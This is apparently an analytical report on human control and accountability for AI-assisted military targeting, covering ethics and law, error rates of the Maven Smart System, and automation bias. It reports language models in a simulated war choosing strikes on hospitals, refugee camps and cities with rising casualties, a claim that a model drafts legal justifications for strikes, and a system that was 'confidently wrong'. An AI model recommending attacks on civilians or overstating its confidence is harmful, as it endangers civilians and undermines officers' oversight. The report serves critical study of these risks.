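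Experts also disagreed about how much a person has to know. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, demanded "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a way to abort the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, objected that people using catapults never had that awareness and could not stop a stone once it was launched. They started from what armed forces already do. A fighter pilot firing at an aircraft beyond visual range has seconds to decide and relies entirely on sensors and computers. At least 30 countries have defensive systems that can shoot down incoming missiles without a person pressing a button for each one.

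Horowitz and Scharre derived three components of meaningful control from such cases. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons. Second, they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they act lawfully. Third, designers have built and tested the weapon, and the armed force has trained its operators, so that people can control it effectively. A person who presses a button to fire a weapon whenever a light bulb comes on meets none of the conditions for an informed decision, even though a human fires every shot.

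This standard is more realistic than full awareness, but it takes current practice as its benchmark, so whatever armed forces already do without controversy will tend to meet it. The examples are mostly about ships, aircraft and missiles, and a sensor can identify an incoming missile much more easily than it can establish what people do inside a municipal building. Horowitz and Scharre allow a pilot to rely, though not blindly, on targets that other people have chosen, because those people are responsible for their part. When a program has chosen the target, there may be nobody who holds that responsibility unless an analyst has checked its work.

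Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, a paper from the US Air University, recommends judging a system by time, geography and discernment to make the standard of meaningful human control more concrete. Limits on time and geography suit a weapon that searches an area for hours, but a decision-support program has no flight time or range to limit. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, states agree that people must remain responsible for decisions on lethal force but do not agree on what makes their control meaningful.

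### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, tried to supply the missing theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They began with John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility, on which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone acting out of a phobia fails the first condition, and someone who has been brainwashed fails the second. They extended the process to include the machines through which people act, and turned each condition into a requirement for designers.

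Their first condition is tracking: the whole system of people and software must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. The test is whether the system would respond appropriately if the facts were different. For example, it should register whether children are at the target, and behave differently if they are. A well-known image classifier learned to separate wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. It gave good results on its photographs, but it was tracking the wrong thing and would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

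The second condition, tracing, requires that the outcome lead back to at least one person who designed or used the system, who is in a position to understand what it can do, and who recognises that others may fairly blame them for its effects. This person need not have been in control at the last moment. A drunk driver who cannot avoid a crash is still responsible for it because of the earlier decision to drink and drive.

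Tracking does not specify whose reasons a system must respond to. They may be those of designers, lawmakers or policy-makers, so a system can remain under human control without responding to its operator's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that human control does not guarantee good conduct. For example, a targeting system could perfectly track the reasons of an army that cared little about civilians.

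### An approval in fifteen seconds

Suppose the officer who approves targets in the invented port campaign has 15 minutes to review 60 proposals. For the municipal building, his screen shows a map, a confidence score, the label "command post" and an estimate of four civilian deaths at night. As before, the program picked the building because the brigade's officers keep visiting it to register houses. The approving officer looks at the entry for 15 seconds and approves the strike.

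Tracking fails here if no step from the program's proposal to the strike depends on why the brigade's officers visited the building. The program would have made the same proposal whether they came to give orders or to sign deeds. The approving officer wants to hit command posts and spare land registries, but he cannot find out which one this is, so his reasons do not affect the result.

The fifteen seconds matter less than whether anyone had independent evidence and whether a contrary fact could still stop the strike. If analysts had already spent three days checking the building against other sources, and would have withdrawn the proposal on learning about the house registrations, the system as a whole would track the facts even though the final approval took only seconds. But an hour would be of little use to an officer whose folder contained only the program's output.

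Tracing is harder to judge because several people each have part of the necessary understanding. The officer knows that he is authorising an attack and will be blamed if it goes wrong, but he may not know how often the program is wrong or what it treats as evidence. Its engineers may know the error rate in their tests but not that an officer would have fifteen seconds to catch an error. The commander who set the pace may not know the error rate or how little time the officer has.

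Earlier choices can make up for this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a pilot who flies with an automatic collision-avoidance system should check beforehand, or have others check, that the cockpit will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. By the same reasoning, the approving officer should have asked before his shift what the program could and could not recognise, and the commander should have asked whether anybody can examine 60 targets in 15 minutes. If they could have found out and did not, the outcome traces back to them.

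The tracing condition is easy to meet because it requires only one knowledgeable person. A senior official who understood the program, expected it to make mistakes and put it into service anyway would satisfy it, even if no subordinate could prevent a mistake. Only the tracking condition rules that case out, and it does not specify how reliable the system must be. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that probabilistic systems can qualify, and suggest setting a reasonable threshold for each purpose. An armed force that applied their theory would still have to decide how many wrongly identified buildings to accept.

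### Sparrow's responsibility gap

For some weapons, it may be impossible to find anyone who can fairly take the blame. Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered. If a human pilot did this, there would be a war crimes trial. Sparrow's argument that nobody could fairly stand trial for the machine's attack runs roughly as follows:

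1. To fight a war justly, we must be able to hold someone justly responsible for the deaths that occur in it.
2. It is unjust to hold people responsible for what they could neither control nor foresee.
3. The designers of a truly autonomous weapon cannot predict all its choices. If they warned the buyer of its limits, the buyer accepted the risk.
4. The commander who sends the weapon out does not choose its targets.
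5. The machine cannot suffer, so punishing it would be pointless.
6. It is therefore unethical to use such weapons.

The fourth step has drawn the most direct reply. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree that someone must be responsible for every action in a war, but suggest a "blank check", in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do, as a minister may resign over a subordinate's mistake. This would give a general a strong reason to test the weapon before accepting. But Sparrow asked whom we can *justly* hold responsible, and volunteering for blame does not make a person deserve it. The proposal is more convincing if the general understood the risks, but then he is probably responsible even without it.

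*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, published in the same journal as Sparrow's article, rejects his picture of the weapon, calls his argument flawed and denies that autonomous weapons are wrong in principle. Sparrow's steps are in tension with each other. A machine that really makes its own decisions starts to resemble an agent that we might blame, while one that doesn't is a complicated tool, and the people who built, tested and deployed it are responsible for its failures. His first premise is also demanding. Bombs with jammed fins have killed people in many wars, sometimes without anyone being at fault, and few would say that this alone made the wars unjust.

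The responsibility gap is smaller for decision support, because a person approves each target. The danger may instead be that the person nearest the strike takes all the blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The officer who had fifteen seconds to approve a target is easy to identify because he signed the approval, but punishing him would not change the program or the timetable. Dorsey criticises the assumption that errors in decision-support software are not critical because human oversight can correct them. Under that assumption, the officer is responsible for catching errors but may not have the means to do so.

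### Honest mistakes under the Rome Statute

Criminal law is the most obvious way to hold a person to account, but it requires proof of what they intended and knew. Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that founded the International Criminal Court, requires both intent and knowledge unless another provision sets a different standard. Under the article, a person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events.

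Two war crimes in the Statute are especially relevant. One is intentionally directing an attack against civilians or civilian objects. The other is intentionally launching an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm "clearly excessive" in relation to the overall military advantage anticipated. The proportionality rule in Additional Protocol I does not contain the word "clearly", so an attack can break the law of war without being a crime under the Statute.

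The officer who approved the strike on the municipal building believed it was a command post. Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility if it negates the mental element of the crime. His mistake meets that test because he did not mean to attack a civilian building. The mistake does not have to be reasonable. Judges might doubt that a very careless mistake was honest, but the program's high score gives him a plausible explanation. He has a similar defence on proportionality, since the screen showed four expected deaths and identified the building as the headquarters of a missile brigade.

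Recklessness is a more difficult case. Suppose the officer knew from tests that one proposal in twenty was wrong. If he approved 1,000 strikes, he could expect about 50 to hit the wrong target, and a prosecutor might argue that he was aware of what would happen in the ordinary course of events. His lawyer would answer that he did not know that any particular target was wrong and aimed every attack at what he believed was a lawful one. Judges at the International Criminal Court have generally read Article 30 as excluding mere recklessness. Additional Protocol I makes certain "wilful" attacks on civilians grave breaches, and the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia read "wilful" to include recklessness. A court using that standard could convict an officer who knowingly disregarded a high error rate, though probably not one who simply trusted the program too much.

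The requirements are this strict because, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out, criminal responsibility usually depends on knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Convicting someone who lacked them would be unfair, however much a government wanted to show that a human was accountable, and a tribunal might well refuse.

### Commanders, states and war torts

Command responsibility has a lower standard. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders are criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The rule applies only if a subordinate committed a crime, so it does not necessarily cover a commander who never asked how his staff used a program, although "should have known" seems to describe him. A program cannot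 commit a crime, and an officer who made an honest mistake has not committed one. The rule would apply if the staff approved targets they knew to be civilian and the commander took no interest. Otherwise a prosecutor would have to charge the commander for his own decisions and again prove intent and knowledge.

National law can punish negligence. American military law, for example, covers dereliction of duty through neglect. A court can ask what a careful officer would have checked, and this closes much of Sparrow's responsibility gap, because people can often foresee a program's errors even if they cannot predict each one. But armed forces usually investigate and prosecute their own members, and may be reluctant to do so. The standard of care also depends partly on normal practice. If everyone in the headquarters follows orders to approve each target in fifteen seconds, an officer can plausibly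 claim to have been as careful as his colleagues. The negligence then lies with those who set the pace, and their share of responsibility for any single death is harder to prove.

A state can be responsible for a violation even if no individual is found guilty. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, whether they relied on a map or a program, and must pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. But a reasonable mistake may not be a violation, because under the rules on attack, commanders are judged by the information reasonably available to them. Victims themselves can seldom enforce the duty to pay compensation, because states generally have immunity in foreign courts and their own judges are often unwilling to review military operations.

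In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof accepted that an autonomous weapon might commit a serious violation without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly, which would leave no one to convict under criminal law. Drawing on the law of civil wrongs, she proposed that states be liable for such violations as "war torts", whether or not an individual was at fault. Domestic law developed similarly in response to factory accidents, so that an injured worker may receive compensation without proving that a particular foreman was to blame. Such liability would also give governments a financial reason to buy better software and allow more time for checks.

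A tort claim works best against a defendant whom a court can compel to pay, and states would have to agree to be compelled. Sparrow could also object that payment is not the same as responsibility. A state can compensate the caretaker's family while everyone involved in the strike keeps their job and nobody tells the family why it happened. But the two kinds of liability can coexist, and a family that has lost its home may value a payment that doesn't depend on proving intent more than a small chance of a trial.

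### Whether numbers displace judgement

Even if an officer is legally responsible for a judgement, he may have stopped exercising it. Dorsey extends her criticism of the casualty cut-off value to decision-support systems, which she thinks could reduce proportionality to a computation. Software can handle quantities, such as the blast radius or the probable number of people inside a building. It is much worse at weighing the consequences of destroying a town's land records, or the value of keeping a ferry route safe for one more week. The officer receives precise figures for the factors that have been counted, but has to remember to consider the others. He may then reach a legally unjustified decision that appears justified by the program's output.

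Military reliance on numerical scores is older than artificial intelligence. During the Vietnam War, the United States measured its progress in the countryside with the Hamlet Evaluation System, which turned reports on enemy presence and government control into scores. Subjective and manipulated reports made the scores unreliable, but the scores still looked like measurements. When software produces such scores quickly and for many targets, people have less time to check where they came from.

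Dorsey and Marta Bo, in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (2025), also worry that these systems could lead officers to ask the legal questions in the wrong order. An attacker must first take all feasible precautions, and only then ask whether the remaining harm is excessive. An officer who sees "4 deaths, limit 10" on a screen may start with the second question and conclude that four deaths are acceptable, without asking whether a smaller bomb or another night would reduce the number to zero. Dorsey and Bo fear that over time a duty to prevent harm could become a way of justifying it.

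Defenders of the software can reply that judgement without numbers is not necessarily better. An officer who guesses that "not many" people live near the target could be wrong by a factor of ten, and nobody could check his reasoning afterwards. A lawyer can challenge a written estimate, and an investigator can compare it with the actual deaths. Armed forces also estimated collateral damage long before the current software existed. The law requires them to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and a program that estimates the harm more accurately improves one side of that comparison.

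This reply is strong on estimating deaths, and Dorsey accepts that such tools can sometimes help prevent violations. It is weaker on the word "excessive", since a better forecast of deaths does not establish how many an attack on a command post would justify. How often officers treat the forecast as if it answered that question is an empirical matter.

### Whether machines could comply better

Supporters of automation also make a humanitarian argument, based on how badly people behave in war. As evidence of this behavior, the American roboticist Ronald Arkin cited the US Army's 2006 survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He argued that robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, though he did not claim they would be perfect. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can wait when a target is uncertain.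 It does not become angry when a comrade is killed, and it could record violations by the humans around it. Arkin designed an "ethical governor", a software component that would block any use of force that the programmed rules did not permit.

He also worried that people under stress interpret new information to fit what they already expect. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Frightened crew members had misread data from the ship's own system, which correctly recorded the aircraft climbing, and reported that it was descending towards them.

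Some military lawyers make the argument in legal terms. Michael Schmitt, a former US Air Force lawyer, and the US Army lawyer Jeffrey Thurnher proposed in 2013 that commanders could programme autonomous weapons with conservative limits on collateral damage and adjust those limits to the situation. The duty to take feasible precautions may require a commander to use an available program that reduces civilian harm. Meerveld and colleagues (2023) argue more broadly in *The Irresponsibility of Not Using AI in the Military* that the debate should weigh human weaknesses as well as those of machines, and should consider decision support throughout military planning. In the port town, a program could compare live video with last week's images and warn the crew that families were carrying bedding into the building.

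Guyot and Moyes (2026), writing for Article 36 in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, reply that such benefits are mostly hypothetical, while the pattern so far has been more attacks with little human evaluation. They call on states to stop using AI to generate targets until there are rules for it. They correctly separate what a system could do from what armed forces use it for. Evidence in favour of a program that warns about families with bedding does not support one that proposes 60 buildings an hour, even if both run on the same software. But this is no reason for a military to give up the warnings, and a ban on generating targets would not require it to.

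Arkin's argument also fits soldiers under fire better than targeting staffs, who work at headquarters and are not afraid for their lives. They may be tired, but software that increases the number of targets will probably tire them further. A machine's lack of fear helps little if the main problem is that nobody knows what a building is used for. Arkin supported a moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons until they could meet his standard, so his position is less permissive than some people who cite him suggest.

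Another objection would remain even if machines performed better. Article 36 holds that the rules of distinction and proportionality get their authority from people who could break them and choose to comply. A machine makes no such choice, even if it never violates a rule. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, concedes that the case for autonomous targeting is strong in some restricted settings, but defends the intuition that killing by machine fails to respect the humanity of the enemy. Arkin's supporters can appeal to the preferences of people who live near the target, most of whom would surely choose an accurate attacker over a respectful one if the difference in accuracy were large and well established. The objection from respect carries more weight while that difference remains unproven.

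### Control or judgement

The United States directive on autonomous weapons, first issued in 2012, requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States avoids the phrase "meaningful human control", and advocates of control regard its wording as weaker. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven approvingly quote a description of "judgement" as "more passive" than "control". A person can judge that an attack is wrong and be unable to stop it. "Appropriate" is also flexible, since the appropriate level for a system that shoots down missiles may be a single decision to switch it on.

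The American wording still has some merit. People have never controlled an artillery shell after firing it, and the law requires them to make a sound decision beforehand. Control can also exist without judgement. The officer with fifteen seconds has complete formal control, because no bomb will fall on the municipal building unless he approves it, and he can refuse for any reason. But he has no basis for deciding whether to refuse. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, similarly warn against assuming from the word "support" that the software strengthens the human role, when it may diminish it.

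The two camps are closer in substance than in wording. Horowitz and Scharre quote an Article 36 briefing that accepts "appropriate" and "human judgement" as terms for the same or similar concepts. The American directive includes requirements that resemble control, such as realistic testing, limits on how long a system operates and clear procedures for switching it off. Guyot and Moyes now ask for "meaningful human judgement, control and accountability".

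Control is probably the better word for autonomous weapons, because the main danger is that nobody can intervene once the weapon is active, but judgement is more accurate for decision support. An armed force could test an officer's judgement by occasionally including a proposal it knows to be wrong and recording whether he rejects it. If he approves a disused school as readily as a missile launcher, his power to refuse gives civilians very little protection.

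## How machines identify targets and how often they are wrong

How often an officer should refuse a proposal depends on how often the software is wrong, and different kinds of software make different kinds of mistakes. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that debates about "military AI" treat many different systems as one thing, so people apply a criticism of one system to another that does not have the fault. For target nomination, it helps to separate programs that recognise objects in images, programs that score people by how closely they resemble known fighters, and platforms that combine many sources of data and rank the results.

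### Objects, people and combined data

Image recognition, or computer vision, labels objects in pictures. Developers start with thousands of images in which people have marked each lorry, tank or building, and adjust the program until its labels match the human ones. When run on new pictures, the program gives each object a label and a confidence score, such as "tank, 0.8". The score reflects how closely the object resembles the tanks in the training images. A score of 0.8 means an 80 per cent chance of being right only if someone has compared many such scores with what was really there. The Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, interviewed by Jon Bateman in *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (2026), describes a demonstration based on a James Bond chase through a market, in which words like "motorbike" and "basket" popped up on the screen.

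A scoring program starts with a list of people whom analysts already regard as fighters and finds patterns that distinguish their records from everyone else's. The records might show whom they call, which phones travel together, or how often they change their number. The program then scores everyone else in the data by how closely they match these patterns. Somebody has to choose the cut-off score above which a person is added to the list. A lower cut-off catches more fighters, but also more people who merely resemble them. Journalists have described Israel's Lavender as a system of this kind.

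A paramedic, a village mayor or a fighter's brother may well call the same numbers as a fighter, so a program that relies on call records can mistake them for fighters. These errors are hard to measure because the program's results can usually be checked only against the analysts' own list of fighters. If the analysts wrongly put a man on that list, the test will count it as a success when the program finds others like him.

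A fusion platform combines these outputs with radar, intercepted signals and text, shows them on one map, and may rank the candidates or suggest a weapon. Wood and colleagues give the example of MetaConstellation, a product from the American data company Palantir that draws on satellites, acoustic detectors, ship-tracking signals and social media posts. They add that journalists often repeat Palantir's marketing without scrutiny. Fusion can expose a mistake when one source contradicts another, but it can also hide one. In the invented port town, an image label and an analyst's note might both rest on the six-year-old database entry about naval spare parts, yet look like two independent reasons to attack on the map.

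### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were filming far more video than its analysts could watch. Google, an early contractor, did not renew its contract after employees protested. Palantir later built the platform that most people now mean by "Maven". CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* recounts how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed it with technology companies in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the corps used the platform to send Ukrainian forces "points of interest", a term that avoided the word "target". On its busiest day it sent 267, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book on the project.

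*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, distinguishes the programme's recognition algorithms from the Maven Smart System. Several contractors trained the algorithms on images and drone video, while the Maven Smart System is the Palantir platform that gathers the feeds and displays them. An accuracy figure for the algorithms therefore does not measure the platform's accuracy, because the platform also holds targets that people found by other means. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Manson described the display as a "Google Earth for war", a map of white dots that each give coordinates, elevation, and whether the object there is friend or foe. The display draws on about 179 data feeds.

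The US military's Maven Smart System had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). At the conference where Mazol spoke, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran, roughly 340 a day. The Pentagon's AI chief said Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

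None of this shows how many of the 13,000 targets the software found and how many were already in a database. Shabibi notes that the number of strikes in Iraq and Syria that Maven's algorithms assisted remains classified.

The language model's role in the system is less certain. According to a list of American defence contracts in Drinkall (2025), *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Anthropic's model Claude became available for classified work in November 2024 through Palantir and Amazon, partly to summarise intelligence. Information about its role in targeting comes from journalists. Military Times reported in March 2026, without giving a source, that Claude ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained*, a weaker source, adds that it assesses the results of strikes. Manson told Bateman that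 language models speed up the steps that lead to a decision but do not find the targets in imagery. GZERO Media (2026) cites her as saying that the number of targets rose from about 1,000 a day to 5,000 once the platform included language models.

These accounts are compatible, since ranking and drafting save staff time even if people or other programs find the targets. The claim about legal justifications is the most serious and has the least support. If it is true, a military lawyer may receive a well-written case for the strike before anyone has examined the facts against it. The model in use may also have changed. In March 2026, Republic World reported that the government had dropped Anthropic from a defence contract and that Claude would stay in Maven only until the military found a replacement.

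Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in remarks broadcast by Democracy Now! that planning about a thousand targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq took 50 to 100 people six months, whereas in the Iran war one person did the equivalent work for about two thousand targets in two weeks. He was promoting his company's product, but if he is right, and that person worked twelve hours a day without a break, they spent about five minutes on each target. Kraus quotes an officer who used the words "Accept. Accept. Accept." to describe agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions.

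### Where the errors come from

Some errors come from outdated records rather than faulty recognition. An old record can look the same as a new one on a targeting platform, and an accurate bomb will then hit whatever has replaced the target. Sources who had heard preliminary findings told CNN that the coordinates of the school struck at Minab were based on outdated intelligence. Better image recognition prevents such a mistake only if someone uses it to check the old record against a recent image.

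Missing records cause a related problem when software estimates collateral damage. Geairon points out in *Deciding under algorithms* that data from war zones seldom include improvised repairs or the informal routes that aid workers use. A forecast of the effects of a strike on a substation may leave out a clinic that neighbours have wired to it.

Labels can also be too coarse for the legal question. In an early case that Manson described to Democracy Now!, Microsoft found finer categories too difficult and settled on two, people and vehicles. An object might cover only three pixels. A program that returned "person" did not help distinguish a fighter from a child, whereas experienced drone screeners could tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a grocery basket. Manson stressed that the algorithms have improved since.

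But finer labels do not remove the problem, because a camera cannot show whether someone is a lawful target. A man with a rifle may be a fighter, a policeman or a farmer guarding his sheep, and a fighter who is surrendering looks much like one who isn't. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Shabibi reports, Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The vehicle was real, but a survivor, who lost an arm, said that he and the two friends who died were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim.

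Recognition gets worse in places that differ from the training images. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, reports that models with a success rate of 70 per cent in Afghanistan fell to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people appeared against green jungle instead of dusty ground. In Ukraine the algorithms at first had trouble with snow and with tanks that had lost their turrets. American staff gathered new satellite images and had companies retrain the algorithms overnight, so such errors can be temporary. They are most likely in the first days of a war in a new place, which is also when armed forces tend to strike the most targets. Airwars notes that weather can also abruptly alter a familiar desert landscape, such as western Iraq, and reduce Maven's accuracy there.

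The enemy also tries to cause errors. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged. Airwars lists decoys among the things that hinder Maven. Camouflage mostly makes a program miss real targets, which harms the army using the program. Civilians are in more danger when something harmless looks like a target, and fighters can cause this by riding in ambulances or passing their phones to relatives.

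A program may report high confidence even in conditions it handles badly, which can mislead an officer who relies on the score. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force system was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions but reported 90 per cent confidence, according to Military Times. The general who disclosed the result called the system "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

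### The 60 per cent figure

In the best-known measurement of Maven, the system identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and less than 30 per cent of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. Military Times reported these figures in the present tense in its article on the Iran war, crediting them to Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report. Manson says in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that the 18th Airborne Corps gave her an unclassified demonstration in about 2023, before her magazine article on the system appeared. The figures therefore probably describe the software of 2023 or early 2024, at least two years before the war.

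The figures are also ambiguous. "Correct 60 per cent of the time" could mean that the program found 60 of every 100 tanks and missed 40, or that 60 of every 100 objects it called tanks were tanks and 40 were something else. Neither reading gives the share of strikes that hit the wrong thing, because analysts and officers are supposed to check a label before anyone drops a bomb. The analysts, who scored 84 per cent, were wrong about one object in six.

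Other early figures are hard to reconcile. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, citing Defense One, reports that the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy a week after the first combat trials began. Kraus, drawing on Manson's book, writes that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong in the early deployment in Somalia. Perhaps the two figures measure different things, or perhaps the first-week figure was too high. In 2024 Brigadier General John Cogbill, deputy commander of the corps that had done most to develop the platform, gave it a "C" and said his colleagues would welcome anything that worked better, AFCEA reported.

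When Mazol and Stanley praised Maven in September 2026, they gave figures for users and targets but no error rate. Image recognition has improved since 2023, and the armed forces have much more footage to train it on, so the 60 per cent figure may well be too low for clear pictures of familiar equipment. Both this and the assumption that the old figure still holds are guesses.

### Why a low error rate can produce a bad list

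The number of civilians on a target list depends partly on how rare fighters are in the population, so even a recent and unambiguous accuracy figure would not be enough to predict it.

In a hypothetical territory with 500,000 adults, 30,000 are fighters. A scoring program flags 90 per cent of the fighters and 2 per cent of everyone else, so it lists 27,000 fighters and 9,400 other people. About 26 per cent of the 36,400 people on the list are not fighters. If the territory had only 5,000 fighters and the program flagged people at the same rates, it would list 4,500 fighters and 9,900 other people, and about 69 per cent of the list would not be fighters.

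| | 30,000 fighters | 5,000 fighters |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters on the list (90%) | 27,000 | 4,500 |
| Other people on the list (2%) | 9,400 | 9,900 |
| Total on the list | 36,400 | 14,400 |
| Share of the list who are not fighters | 26% | 69% |
| Share of all 500,000 adults classified correctly | 97.5% | 97.9% |

The program's overall accuracy is slightly higher in the second case, but its list goes from mostly right to mostly wrong. A program that never listed anybody would be even more accurate, at 99 per cent. If *p* is the share of adults who are fighters, *s* the share of fighters that the program flags and *f* the share of others that it flags, the share of the list that is wrong is *f*(1 − *p*) divided by *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*). This share rises as *p* falls, so a list can get worse during a war with no change in the software, because many of the fighters have died or left.

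Raising the cut-off makes the list more accurate but leaves out more fighters. If a stricter setting flags 60 per cent of the 30,000 fighters and 0.5 per cent of the others, the list contains 18,000 fighters and 2,350 other people, and the share wrongly listed falls to about 12 per cent. The army now misses 12,000 fighters instead of 3,000, and a commander under pressure to produce targets will be tempted to lower the cut-off again.

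Human review helps too. Suppose reviewers remove half of the wrongly listed people from the original list, and no fighters. That would be a good result for reviewers with little time and no other information, but the list would still include 4,700 people who are not fighters, about 15 per cent of those remaining. To do better, the reviewers need evidence that the program did not use, because the people it wrongly flagged all look like fighters in its data.

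These rates are made up, and an army doesn't necessarily attack everyone on such a list. But the arithmetic applies to any search for something rare, such as the few command posts among a coast's many municipal buildings.

The number of wrong strikes depends on the total number of strikes as well as the error rate. An air force that carries out 1,000 strikes and hits the wrong target in 10 per cent of them makes 100 wrong strikes. If new software halves the error rate to 5 per cent and lets the air force carry out 2,000 strikes, it still makes 100. If Maven's capacity had really risen from 1,000 targets a day to 5,000, the error rate would have had to fall by four-fifths to keep the number of wrong targets level. Supporters of the software can answer that some of the extra strikes would have happened anyway, with worse information, or that the extra strikes shorten the war. Either may be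 true in a particular campaign, but a lower error rate does not show that either is.

### Language models in simulated command

Software could also recommend an unlawful attack after identifying the target correctly. For example, a language model that proposes courses of action might recommend striking a building it has correctly identified as a hospital. Drinkall's study tested for this by adapting an earlier simulation in which language models played national governments in a crisis.

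In each run, a single language model played six unnamed nations in an air war over 14 turns. Each nation chose three actions per turn from a menu of 30, which ranged from diplomacy to military strikes. The menu included five strikes on military targets, five on facilities with both military and civilian uses, such as a power station or a port, and five on civilian targets: an airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city. Drinkall ran the simulation 30 times with each of three models, splitting the runs equally among the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

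| Model | Runs with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 (Meta) | about two-thirds | 3.47 (2.03 to 4.91) |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | about one-third | 1.50 (0.41 to 2.59) |
| Gemini-2.5 (Google) | about one-sixth | 0.90 (0.11 to 1.69) |

All three models chose civilian targets in some runs. The intervals are wide because there were only 30 runs, and the difference in the number of civilian strikes was statistically reliable only between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5. However, GPT-4o was less likely than LLaMA-3.1 to strike even one civilian target. The region made little difference to attacks on civilian targets. All the models struck dual-use facilities much more often than civilian targets, about 15 to 17 times per run.

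The strikes also became more harmful as the crisis went on. Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use target a casualty figure based on three historical attacks, from 5 deaths for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 deaths in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A military staff would probably consult planning software repeatedly during a campaign, so a test with a single question would miss this change.

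Each run involved 252 choices, with six nations taking three actions in each of 14 turns, and even LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian target only about 1.4 per cent of the time. That is still far too often for a staff that makes thousands of decisions, though the study's design may have inflated the rate. Half of the available actions were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression, and no real planning system should offer "refugee camp" as an option. The study also had no human players for comparison, and people given the same options might have chosen civilian targets too.

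The models are also old. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, Meta released LLaMA-3.1 two months later and Google released Gemini-2.5 in 2025. All three companies have since released newer models. The test did not include Claude, the model that journalists report is used in Maven. Drinkall does not claim that the rates predict how a model adapted for military use would behave. The large difference between models under identical instructions is more useful to an armed force than the rates themselves, because it means that replacing the model in a planning system could change how often the system proposes attacks on civilians, even if the rules stay the same. Military staff would need to repeat such tests before relying on a new model.

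## Experiments and surveys on people who receive machine advice

An officer who reviews a program's proposals may trust them too much or too little. Automation bias may lead him to approve a strike on a land registry because the program labelled it a command post. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is reliable, may lead him to ignore a correct warning that families are inside a building. Psychologists divide automation bias into errors of commission, where a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert.

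An experiment to measure these errors in targeting would ideally have serving staff, a realistic program and pace, and a known right answer for every case. Published experiments each have some of these features, and their results differ widely.

### Cadets, the public and ten aircraft

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. The cadets had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and learned after each whether they were right. Then they identified ten more, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In the first five of the ten, they could see enough to find the answer, but in some of the harder ones a feature was completely hidden.

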